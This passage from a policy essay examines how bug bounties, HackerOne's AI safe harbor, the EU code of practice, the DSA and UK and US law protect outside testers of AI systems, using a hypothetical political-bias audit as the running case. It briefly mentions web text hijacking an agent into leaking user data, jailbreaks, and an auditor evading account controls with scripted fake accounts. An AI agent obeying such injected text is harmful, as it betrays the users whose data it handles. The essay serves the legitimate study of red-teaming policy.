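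On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers three main areas:

- AI agents that cause harm, for example when text on a web page hijacks a customer's agent and makes it leak her data.
- Leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning.
- Ways around the company's account controls, including its defenses against automation and its bans.

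This is a real expansion, but it leaves out most of what red teamers and bias researchers study. Jailbreaks are out of scope, as are general ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and the company can take discrete steps to fix them. A five-point difference in refusal rates between conservatives and liberals would probably meet neither condition, because any harm is spread thinly over many people and there is unlikely to be one obvious fix.

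OpenAI pays for attacks that hijack agents only if they work at least 50% of the time. This keeps it from paying for flukes, but it is a bad measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, yet a criminal who tried it on 1,000 customers could expect to succeed about 100 times.

Under the third area, OpenAI will consider paying someone who shows how to evade its account controls, but it makes no comparable offer to the political auditor, who might have to evade them to finish her study. She could report any weakness she found, but calling the whole audit a test of account controls would be a pretext.

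According to SecurityWeek, the Safety Bug Bounty follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty, with several additions. If those rules include a safe harbor, it probably applies to the safety bounty too. It is less clear whether the safe harbor would protect someone whose jailbreak didn't qualify. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its separate policy on cataloging software vulnerabilities, and encourages people to report them through dedicated channels.

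### xAI's separate channels

xAI sends reports about security flaws to a bounty program on HackerOne and reports about jailbreaks to a separate safety email address. It pays up to $20,000 for a critical security flaw. The file with these instructions expired on June 7, 2026, so the details may have changed.

Testers participate at their own risk, and the terms limit most of what they could recover from xAI to $200. The instructions contain no promise not to sue testers, although the separate HackerOne policy might. People can email xAI about jailbreaks they have already found, but having an address to write to doesn't give them the permission that xAI's January 2025 usage policy required.

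### Programs that identify the tester

Testers have to identify themselves to get what most of these programs offer. Anthropic's bounty program, for example, requires a tester to create her accounts with a HackerOne email address and add her HackerOne username to her requests. This is reasonable when she is looking for a way into Anthropic's servers, because it helps the company distinguish her from an attacker. But if she were auditing how Claude treats the public, it would let the company recognize every question as hers.

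OpenAI invites researchers to apply to private campaigns on particular harms. Applicants to its biology bounty must give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. An ordinary account therefore qualifies in a sense, but only after OpenAI has approved its owner. Accepted applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy is easier to justify for instructions on growing a pathogen than for most other findings, but a tester who wants to publish should read the agreement before starting work.

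OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI vets the applicants, commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. The network can bring in expertise OpenAI lacks, but OpenAI chooses what its members test.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for people whose ordinary security work looks dangerous. Anthropic's safeguards restrict some activities with almost no legitimate defensive use, such as developing ransomware, and others that both attackers and defenders need, such as finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub (last updated July 23, 2026), cybersecurity professionals can apply for access to certain models for legitimate work.

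A verified professional can use Claude for work that the safeguards would otherwise block. This helps her examine other people's software, but it makes her account less useful for auditing Claude, because she may get answers that an ordinary customer can't.

Anthropic also gives free Claude credits to some AI researchers. Credits can matter a lot for a benchmark with a million questions, but the political audit costs very little to run, so its tester needs permission more than money.

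### The wider industry

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies.

The companies that did address AI flaws put some types in scope far more often than others. Attempts to extract a model were in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) 71% of the time, compared with 45% for harmful output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for hallucinations.

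Companies have some good reasons to limit which reports they pay for. A company can verify that someone has extracted its model, and it can often fix the flaw. Paying a bounty for every false statement by a chatbot would be expensive and nearly endless. But a promise not to sue costs nothing per report, so these reasons don't justify limiting legal protection. Piao and colleagues also found that most public AI incidents concerned content safety, whereas companies' policies tended to address technical vulnerabilities.

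*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual ranking of AI companies, has a new indicator that covers whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. The indicator measures only disclosure, so a company could presumably satisfy it by publishing a policy hostile to evaluators. Across all 100 indicators, the 13 companies scored about 41 on average, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last place with 14.

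Anthropic earned a point on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did. One of those two was for a bug bounty that covered the model itself. Wan and colleagues finished their scoring in 2025, before OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty. Anthropic reports that it runs bounties for flaws in its classifiers in addition to the program in its public policy of May 2026.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

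HackerOne announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. In 2022, it had introduced the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, a similar statement for conventional security research. HackerOne sells AI red teaming and other testing services, so it benefits when companies invite people to test their systems.

CyberScoop's independent report presents the framework as an attempt to do for AI research what the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy did for security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for more guidance and turned to the industry when it didn't receive any.

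HackerOne defines good-faith AI research as using an AI system to test for, investigate or correct a potential "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". The tester must avoid harming people and use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users. HackerOne says research may not qualify if, for example, the tester demands payment before revealing a finding, takes sensitive data, causes unnecessary damage, or copies the system to build a competing product.

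A company that adopts the statement makes three commitments. It exempts the research from conflicting terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis". It will not sue or report the tester, even if she bypasses its technical measures. If someone else sues her, it will help show that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and it has the information.

The table compares the statement with the 2024 drafts and with Anthropic's bounty policy.

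| | 2024 drafts | HackerOne, January 2026 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Any behavior of the AI system | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code |
| Legal action | No lawsuits or threats | No lawsuits | No lawsuits |
| Reports to the authorities | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned |
| Conflicting terms | Waived for the research | Limited exemption | No waiver |
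| Authorization | Expressly under the CFAA | Yes, in general terms | Not mentioned |
| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not the company alone, according to HackerOne's guidance | Anthropic alone |
| Suspended accounts | Reasonable efforts, appeals and reinstatement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

HackerOne's statement is close to the 2024 legal draft, and its guidance cites work by Klyman and Longpre among the recommendations it follows. The statement adds a promise not to report testers but has no equivalent of the technical safe harbor, so a company could adopt it in full and still close testers' accounts. A tester could fairly argue that the company shouldn't ban her for breaking a term from which it has exempted her, but an automated system would probably have banned her before she could make that argument.

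The framework also has a large gap, because HackerOne explains that adopting a safe harbor "does not change the program scopes". If Anthropic adopted it but left jailbreaks out of scope, a red teamer would have reason to doubt that it covered her. To give her real protection, a company has to both adopt the statement and list its models' behavior as something outsiders may test.

### Who has adopted it

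No major AI developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the framework. In its launch statement, HackerOne (2026) named no adopters. It listed Anthropic among the organizations that trust HackerOne, which makes Anthropic a customer but doesn't mean it has adopted the framework. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy leaves the fields for both safe harbors blank, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic had adopted neither.

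CyberScoop reported in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over their security research programs. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

HackerOne turns on the Gold Standard, its safe harbor for ordinary security research, by default for new programs, but a company has to choose the AI version. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the Gold Standard in 171 (29%) of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account in May 2026, when the statement was four years old. The project has not published its raw data, so this figure is only a rough guide. If it is about right, the Gold Standard has spread slowly, and the optional AI version will probably spread more slowly unless customers or regulators ask for it.

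### The political audit under these promises

Suppose a chatbot company had adopted HackerOne's statement and put its app in scope, and the auditor suspected that the service refused conservatives more often than liberals. She could easily describe this as a potential unintended outcome. If the company turned out to have set up its filters that way on purpose, she could still say that she was testing for an unintended flaw when she began.

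The condition on how she uses her results is harder to meet. She must use them primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or its users, but her main aim may be to inform voters. She could argue that unequal treatment harms the users who experience it, but a refusal to discuss tax policy is hard to describe as a safety problem. HackerOne advises people in doubt to ask the company first, but asking would reveal the audit.

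If she does qualify, the company can't sue her over the script, the 34 accounts or the invented users. She has to report her findings to the company, but the statement doesn't require her to register beforehand or wait before publishing. She could then test the service without warning, which is what her method needs most. She couldn't do so if the company's bounty rules made her sign up with a HackerOne address, as Anthropic's and xAI's do.

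OpenAI's 2024 promise, if it is still in force, is the strongest by a developer, at least for this audit. A university researcher would count as "academic" on either reading, but she would also have to show that political bias is a matter of model safety. If she succeeds, she has a good claim to protection from a lawsuit, though she may have broken OpenAI's rule against "unsolicited safety testing". If her audit doesn't count as safety testing, she hasn't broken that rule, but she has no protection when OpenAI objects to her script and false names.

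Anthropic's promise is easier to confirm but would not help her. Her audit concerns the model's responses, so she would not be testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability. She would also break the rule against retaining any data she collects, because she has to save 2,280 answers to compare them. That rule makes sense for someone who has accidentally gained access to a customer database, but nobody could do an audit under it.

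Under any of these promises, she could still lose all 34 accounts. For now, running the audit with 34 volunteers is safer than relying on a company's safe harbor.

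## Protections that governments can give

Legislators can write a rule that covers every developer, change what counts as a crime, and leave the protection in place until they vote to remove it. A company's promise binds only that company and can't prevent a prosecution, and the company may remove it the next time it updates its website. In their 2025 policy brief, Klyman and colleagues argued that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies don't adopt them voluntarily.

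In July 2023, leading AI companies voluntarily pledged to the White House that they would "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept the pledge. They were campaigning for a safe harbor at the time, but their assessment fits the companies' policies, whose protections were mostly limited to security research.

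Governments, mainly in Europe, have begun to protect testers. So far they have done much more for testers chosen by a company or an official than for people with ordinary accounts.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from what those models can do. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, describes a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign the code can show that they obey the act by following the code, while others have to show it by other means.

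Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. Under Measure 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, this access covers the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought (the model's written reasoning), and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe under the code. Signatories also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' questions and answers without the evaluators' permission.

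The same measure forbids "any legal or technical retaliation" over the evaluators' testing or publications. An evaluator keeps this protection as long as she meets five conditions:

- She doesn't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
- She doesn't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If she comes across such data, she collects only what she needs, doesn't spread it, and deletes it as soon as the law allows.
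- She doesn't intentionally use her access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
- She doesn't use her findings to threaten anyone. Publishing on a timetable agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat.
- She follows the company's published disclosure procedure.

The code doesn't define technical retaliation, but closing an evaluator's account because of her results is an obvious example. It is less clear whether an automated ban counts, because "retaliation" suggests a motive, which software lacks. But the measure covers any retaliation "as a consequence of their testing", and a company that refused to restore the account after learning the facts would have trouble justifying the refusal.

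The timing rules are better for testers than those in the 2024 draft by Longpre and colleagues. A company's disclosure procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The political auditor would usually wait no more than about six weeks after reporting her results, instead of 90 days.

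The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the relevant one here. Meta, Midjourney and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are not on the list. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so a small company's signature may have no practical effect on evaluators.

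Anthropic's signature is in slight tension with its public bug bounty, which sets no deadline for giving testers permission to publish. The two may not conflict, because the bounty does not cover the behavior of Anthropic's models. But an evaluator who tests a Claude model should ask which procedure applies.

### Whether the code covers ordinary accounts

Samwald and colleagues define an independent external evaluator as a person or organization that doesn't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and that reaches its conclusions without the company controlling them. Someone like Reid Southen could therefore qualify without a university's backing. However, the company chooses among the applicants, using criteria it must publish.

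Signatories must also arrange separate outside evaluations as part of their full risk assessment, and the requirements for these are stricter. The evaluators need significant expertise in the particular risk, technical experience, and suitable information security. If they need confidential commercial information, they must agree to protect it.

The political auditor hasn't applied to anyone for access and has only ordinary accounts. Measure 3.5 mentions several ways to provide access, such as an API or the company's own hardware, but not ordinary accounts. She could argue that she fits the definition of an independent evaluator, and that signatories have agreed to interpret the code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. But the ban on retaliation protects "the independent external evaluators", which in context most naturally means the people the company gave access to, so she would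 be unwise to rely on that argument.

Another problem is that the code may not cover her subject, political bias. Signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior. When they decide what else to assess, they also have to consider risks to democratic processes, free expression and non-discrimination, and the code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. A company could therefore treat political bias as a systemic risk, but it could also conclude that a five-point gap in refusal rates is too small to count.

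Even a selected evaluator has no obvious way to enforce the promise. She could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A company that broke the code would weaken its claim to be complying with the AI Act. Under the Act, the Commission can fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The risk of a fine gives the company a real reason to comply, but it wouldn't pay the evaluator's legal bills or get her account reopened quickly.

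### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, gives researchers rights that don't depend on a company's agreement. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The DSA gives researchers access to two kinds of data. Vetted researchers can obtain records that the public can't see, such as internal data on what a service recommends. They apply through a national regulator and must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. They don't need a university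 affiliation, but they must meet several of the same conditions. In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the DSA include harm to fundamental rights and elections.

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. The Commission found that X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that X put unnecessary barriers in the way of those who applied for access. The fine also covered X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

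X had relied on a similar ban when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in California. Under the DSA, X broke the law simply by enforcing such a ban against eligible researchers. This is the best precedent for what AI testers need, because terms of service are the barrier they meet first and most often.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission extended these rules to a chatbot for the first time. Its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). After that, it could face fines of up to 6% of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Grok, the chatbot built into X, was already under investigation.

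It is not clear how much of ChatGPT this will allow researchers to study. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) explains that the designation covers the service's retrieval of information but not its conversational function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the decision to stay open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months.

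The split between retrieving and talking would divide the political audit. If ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question about a candidate, the exchange looks like search. If it declines to discuss a wealth tax and runs no search, the refusal may fall outside the rules. Its answers also appear in private chats, so OpenAI could argue that they aren't publicly accessible data.

A vetted researcher might do better by asking for OpenAI's own records of how often ChatGPT refuses questions on each topic. But OpenAI would supply the data, so she would still want ordinary accounts to check it against, and Article 40 gives her no express right to open accounts for invented users. She would also have to study risks in Europe, so instead of comparing American conservatives and liberals, she would have to compare, say, supporters of different German parties.

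### Tests that can produce illegal images

For some subjects, criminal law is a bigger problem for testers than the company's terms. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that it is a crime under UK law to create or possess sexual images of children, even if an AI model generated them. To find out whether an image generator will make such images, a tester has to ask it for one. If the safeguards fail, she has her finding but may also have committed a serious offense.

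The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks down and removes this material, also says in *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester could commit an offense by inadvertently creating an illegal image. Developers face the same risk when they test their own models.

The 2024 proposals don't cover research that is already illegal, as Klyman and colleagues accept. The UK has started to change the law itself.

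The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, create defenses for technology testers whom the minister has authorized. These testers can investigate whether someone made or adapted a system to produce prohibited material, or whether a system can be used to produce it. The defenses can cover offenses involving sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, among others. One of these offenses is requesting the creation of a fake intimate image of an adult, so a tester might need the defense for her prompt even when the model refuses.

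The minister can attach conditions to an authorization, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. Breaking a condition can become an offense punishable with a fine. The UK government's announcement of the plan, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. It also promised a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

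The act became law on April 29, 2026, and its testing provisions came into force on June 29. However, those provisions only allow the minister to create defenses through regulations. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who introduced them, told the House of Lords that Parliament would have to approve the regulations, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government does not appear to have made any yet. Until it does, a tester who creates an illegal image has no more protection than before the act.

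The scheme will also leave gaps once it starts. The list of offenses doesn't include hacking, so an authorized tester who broke into a system would still be committing a crime. The defense wouldn't stop a company from suing her or closing her account. The act permits testing but doesn't require developers to test or to let outsiders test. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

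Better tests of commercial services would address only part of the problem. According to the government's factsheet, offenders adapt off-the-shelf models to produce abuse images and sell the results to each other. The act makes it an offense to make or possess these adapted models, though this offense was not yet in force when the act passed. The testing defense could let approved organizations examine the models.

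The United States does not appear to have an equivalent federal scheme. Federal law gives a defense to someone who possessed fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That defense may protect a tester who gets one by accident, but it doesn't work for measuring how often a safeguard fails, because a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to produce ten illegal images in 1,000 attempts. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy doesn't help either, since it concerns only the CFAA.

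### Proposals in the United States

In the 2024 memo for FAS, Klyman and colleagues made two recommendations to Congress. The first was to widen a bug bounty at the Department of Defense. Congress had told the department to create one only for security vulnerabilities in the AI models it was adopting. The memo's draft text for the next annual defense bill would extend the bounty to "unsafe model behaviors" and give the department 180 days to make the change, if Congress provided the money.

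The draft would also require the Secretary of Defense to ensure, "as may be appropriate", that the department's contracts allow participation in the bounty. A vendor that wanted the department's business would then have to accept some outside testing of its model.

The second recommendation was a legal safe harbor. Section 9 of a bill called the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act already contained one for research on social media. Klyman and colleagues thought it probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API, and asked Congress to cover generative AI in that bill and in others. Researchers were then seeking a Section 1201 exemption, but Klyman and colleagues considered it too narrow on its own because testers could still face liability under other laws such as the CFAA.

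The memo mixes the safe harbor with a different request, that AI companies share data about their systems with researchers. Both would be useful, but the safe harbor matters more for the political audit, because a company could share a great deal of data and still ban everyone who tested its chatbot.

President Biden's 2023 executive order asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for guidance on red teaming. Klyman and colleagues also suggested that this guidance could include protections for independent researchers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

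Congress does not appear to have enacted either recommendation. The better-known bills of 2025 protect insiders. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, protects certain employees of large developers who report serious dangers. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced that May, would cover employees and contractors. The federal bill might protect a red teamer working for OpenAI under contract, but it would not protect a customer who finds the same flaw. It is unclear whether any other state or federal bill of 2025 or 2026 would give outsiders a general right to test.

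The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 may help a little with publication. It voids terms in standard contracts that stop customers from reviewing a product or assessing its performance. Congress was thinking of hotels and shops that penalized bad reviews, but an individual's published audit of a chatbot is quite plausibly an assessment of its performance. That would give the political auditor a good answer to Anthropic's clause on reputational harm. The Act would not excuse her script or her invented users, because it protects what customers say about a service, not how they gather their evidence.

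### A statute, a charging policy and a purchasing condition

These instruments protect different people from different things. The table uses the UK testing scheme, the Justice Department's 2022 policy and the draft defense bill as examples.

| | Statutory defense | Prosecution policy | Purchasing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK scheme for authorized testing | 2022 policy on the CFAA | Bounty clause in the 2024 FAS draft |
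| Whom it protects | People the minister authorizes | Anyone whose conduct fits the policy | People who join the department's bounty |
| From what | Conviction for the listed offenses | Federal charges under the CFAA | A vendor's refusal to allow the bounty |
| What it leaves | Lawsuits, bans and other crimes | Lawsuits, bans and state charges | Prosecution, and disputes outside the bounty |
| Who can remove it | The minister can withdraw an authorization, Parliament the power | The Justice Department alone | Congress, or the department where it finds the clause inappropriate |

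A prosecution policy is the quickest protection for a government to write and covers the most people, including those with ordinary accounts, but it is also the easiest to reverse.

A legislature can go much further than the UK did. A bill for AI services modeled on the Knight Institute's 2022 proposal could block lawsuits as well as prosecutions, without requiring official approval first. It could void any contract term that a company used to punish good-faith testing, much as the DSA overrides X's ban on scraping. It could also require companies to restore testers' accounts, which no US proposal discussed here would do.

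Governments can set purchasing conditions without passing a general new law, and the US government already uses them to influence chatbots' politics. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write these requirements into their contracts. An agency that cares about neutrality has good reason to want outsiders to test for it, so it could also require each vendor to accept good-faith audits of its public service. The political auditor would then benefit without dealing with the agency. But she wouldn't be a party to the contract, so she might not be able to enforce it in court, and a company that didn't sell to the government could ignore the condition.

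### Misuse, cost and the choice of testers

Criminals have more to gain from a statutory defense than from a company's promise not to sue. Someone whom the police catch with sexual images of children has a strong reason to claim he was testing a safeguard. The UK scheme requires testers to get authorization beforehand, so he would have to produce it. Klyman and colleagues prefer to decide afterward whether a tester followed the rules, which works for research on bias or bad medical advice because falsely claiming to be a tester does much less damage there. Legislators can use different approaches for different kinds of testing.

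The cost to companies depends on what the law requires. Companies that sign the EU code must give evaluators free access, assess applications and arrange suitable security. This is a modest expense for Google but could be a serious one for a startup, and the code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for support. A ban on retaliation is far cheaper, since leaving honest testers alone costs a company almost nothing. Legislators could therefore apply the ban to every developer and require only the largest to provide access.

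Testers bear some costs too. The UK's power to charge fees could make its scheme too expensive for individual researchers, even though the act doesn't limit authorization to organizations. Waiving the fee for people who publish their results would solve this cheaply.

The hardest problem is how officials select researchers. Klyman and colleagues warn that companies that pick their own researchers are likely to show favoritism, and ministers may do the same. A government that uses a chatbot to answer questions from the public has reason to dislike embarrassing findings about that chatbot, and a government that has accused researchers of political bias may not authorize them.

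Independent bodies could make some of these decisions instead of companies and politicians. In September 2026, FAS, which had published the 2024 memo by Klyman and colleagues, proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund AI evaluators and assign them to audits neutrally. This could work well for professional audits, where evaluators depend on the companies that hire them. But accreditation would still limit who qualifies, and an artist who notices that an image generator copies films is unlikely to be accredited.

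Officials have good reason to select testers when a successful test produces an illegal image or instructions for a weapon, but very little reason to do so for the political audit, which produces a few thousand opinions about tax policy. The law could protect that kind of testing by setting rules for conducting it, as the Knight Institute proposed for social media, and letting anyone who follows them proceed without asking permission.
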